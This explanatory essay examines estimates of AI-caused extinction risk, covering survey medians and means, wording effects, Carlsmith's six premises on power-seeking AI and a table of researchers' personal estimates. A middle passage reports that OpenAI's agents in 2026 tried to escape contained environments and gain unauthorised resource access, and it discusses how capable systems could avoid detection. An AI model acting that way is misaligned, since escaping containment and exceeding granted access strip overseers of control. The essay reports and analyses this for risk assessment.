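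AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025, according to its *FAQ*. The 2023 answers predate the break-in at Hugging Face and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so opinion may have shifted. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, 35% of AI Impacts' respondents preferred slower progress, but the two surveys differed in their questions and respondents.

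### How likely researchers think extinction is

AI Impacts also asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023, each respondent received one of three versions of the question.

| Version of the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Caused by future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
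| Caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because some people gave very high answers. If five people answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 55%, the median is 5% and the mean is 16.2%. The headline "researchers put the risk at 5%" leaves out most of this disagreement.

The median answer to the question about control was twice as high as the median for the other question without a time limit. It should have been lower, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction. The same thing happened in 2022, when AI Impacts suggested that the cause might be chance, or that a specific story can seem more believable than a general one. Chance is a weaker explanation now that the result has recurred in much larger groups.

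Other wording can have a far bigger effect on estimates. In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, discussed in the AI Impacts FAQ, some people first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then answered in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those from the ordinary question. AI Impacts replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that respondents who have thought a lot about advanced AI give estimates similar to or slightly higher than those of other respondents.

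### Who answers such surveys

If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the results would exaggerate the field's concern. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also objects that the framing of the questions promotes such fears. AI Impacts points out that its invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk, and that 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5%.

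This is good evidence against the suspicion that campaigners produced the result, but it also means that part of the evidence for the 5% comes from people who had hardly thought about the subject.

A self-selected audience can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median between 40% and 60% in a survey at Harvard University, taken before the event began, that used a slightly altered version of the first question. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports answers to the same question from 241 language models, but these aren't a neutral second opinion because the models learned from human writing, including writing about this risk.

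For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question: "What worries you most about AI?" They wanted to know whether a public debate full of extreme promises and threats represented researchers' opinions. In RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team concluded that the survey suggests researchers are not concerned about this threat. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% of the respondents saw more benefits than risks in AI, and 9% the reverse.

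The UCL and AI Impacts results are compatible, since someone can worry most about false information and still give extinction a 5% chance. AI Impacts, which has a stake in how the two surveys compare, notes that the UCL survey had a response rate of only 4%.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) divided the argument into six premises about what happens by 2070, because readers can't tell from a single number which part of the argument a person doubts. Each premise is conditional on the earlier ones being true.

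1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that confer power, makes plans, and understands how power would help it.
2. People have strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in this way, and cause a great deal of damage, say more than $1 trillion.
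5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered.
6. This is an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly that it destroys most of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith multiplied his probabilities for the six premises and got about 5%, which he called "highly-unstable". In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%.

Small changes in the steps are enough to produce a revision of this size. For simplicity, suppose that all six premises have the same probability:

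| Probability of each premise | Probability of all six |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% |
| 60% | 4.7% |
| 70% | 11.8% |
| 80% | 26.2% |
| 90% | 53.1% |
| 98.5% | 91.3% |

Raising the probability of every premise from 60% to 70% multiplies the total probability by two and a half. Few people could say what evidence would justify 70% rather than 60%, so the total is much less certain than any single premise.

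Dividing the argument into premises makes it easier to see what new evidence affects. Carlsmith wrote in 2021 that people should be very worried if early AI agents tried to break out of contained environments or get unauthorised access to resources. OpenAI's agents did both in 2026. Their behaviour makes the third and fourth premises more plausible, though the damage was far less than $1 trillion. If it raised the probability of one premise from 60% to 90% and left the others at 60%, the overall probability would rise from 4.7% to 7%.

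The incident provides less evidence about the fifth premise, because people regained control. Carlsmith did not think power-seeking systems were certain to succeed, since serious failures could lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements. But he expected more capable systems to give fewer warnings, because they would be better at predicting what people would detect.

### Whether splitting the argument makes the answer too low

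Yudkowsky has criticised estimates of this kind as a "multiple-stage fallacy", because a long list of steps can make almost anything look improbable.

People hesitate to give any step a very high probability. If six steps each have a true probability of 95%, the chance of all six is 74%, but a cautious forecaster who says 80% for each gets 26%. People may also judge each step separately when the steps depend on each other. Suppose two steps each have a 50% chance, but the second always happens if the first does. The chance of both is 50%, not 25%. A list of steps also covers only one route to the outcome. If there were four independent routes with a 5% chance each, the chance that at least one led to catastrophe would be about 19%.

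Carlsmith avoided treating the premises as independent by making each one conditional on the earlier ones, and he stated that his estimate covered only one kind of AI risk. Excessive caution is harder to rule out, because nobody knows the true probabilities of the steps.

Splitting an argument into steps can also make the final probability too high. A writer may leave out a necessary step, or a detailed story may persuade people more than it should, as may have happened with AI Impacts' question about control. It therefore makes sense to estimate the total probability directly as well, and to investigate any large difference between the two estimates.

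### What each number assumes

An entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest put the probability of existential catastrophe from loss of control at about 6% if artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, arrives by 2070. Carlsmith's original 5% already accounts for the chance that nobody builds such systems by then, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. If AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2070, the entry's 6% would contribute 3 percentage points to the overall risk.

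MIRI's leadership puts the probability of human extinction above 90% without an aggressive policy response. If extinction depended on six equally likely steps, each would need a probability of more than 98% to produce that estimate. MIRI's leaders expect current training methods to miss the intended goal by default, so they do not see the steps as separate chances to avert the disaster.

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) lists the personal estimates that Evan Hubinger (Anthropic's head of alignment), Geoffrey Irving (formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI) and Marcus Williams (OpenAI) gave in 2026.

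| Who | Estimate | Of what | By when | On what condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents, 2023 (median) | 5% | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No limit | None |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | About 5%, later over 10% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | None |
| Contest entry | About 6% | Existential catastrophe from loss of control | Not given here | AGI by 2070 |
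| MIRI's leadership | Over 90% | Extinction | No date | No aggressive policy response |
| Hubinger | Over 10% | Extinction | Within a decade | None |
| Irving | About 50% | Extinction | No date | None |
| Marcus Williams | 70% | Extinction | Within three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |

Someone who accepts MIRI's figure could still have a much lower overall estimate. Suppose an aggressive policy response has a 40% chance of happening and would reduce the risk from 90% to 10%. The overall risk is then 58%.

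These conditions are easily lost. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, argues that such figures have no data behind them, but restates Hubinger's "within the next decade" as "by 2030". Estimates also refer to different outcomes. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Christiano avoided giving a number, but Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

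### The forecasters' record

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, put the probability at 10% to 20% in August 2026. Scribner quotes him as adding that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Knowledge of AI doesn't necessarily make someone good at forecasting, and nobody has a record of predicting human extinction.

Forecasts of AI progress have a mixed record. Epoch AI found that the median forecasts for 2025 on tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. Longer forecasts have done worse. An early version of *Thousands of AI Authors* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported that the 2023 respondents expected AI to need 27 years to become able to solve long-standing mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize problems. Alpöge and Claude proved one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, after three years. The combined forecast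 gave a 50% chance of success within 27 years, so it allowed for an earlier date, but the miss is large.

The same respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but at every occupation only by 2116. Much of the 69-year gap probably comes from the wording, because the two questions are so similar.

Humanity's continued survival would provide little evidence about whose estimate of extinction risk is best. Someone who puts the risk at 5% gives survival a 95% chance, and someone who puts it at 0.4% gives survival a 99.6% chance, which is only about 1.05 times higher. Carlsmith's intermediate premises are more useful for comparing forecasts, because people can check whether AI systems seek power, and how much damage they do, before any final catastrophe.

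AI Impacts defends asking for guesses anyway. The surveys show that some people who work in AI worry about extinction, contrary to what many had assumed. Governments deciding whether to regulate AI also have to act on some view of the risk, even if nobody states it as a number.

The surveys can also help locate disagreements. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which AI experts gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting other events, gave 0.38%. Yet in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert. The groups and dates differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the disagreement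 is more about the consequences of AI's capabilities than about how capable AI will become.
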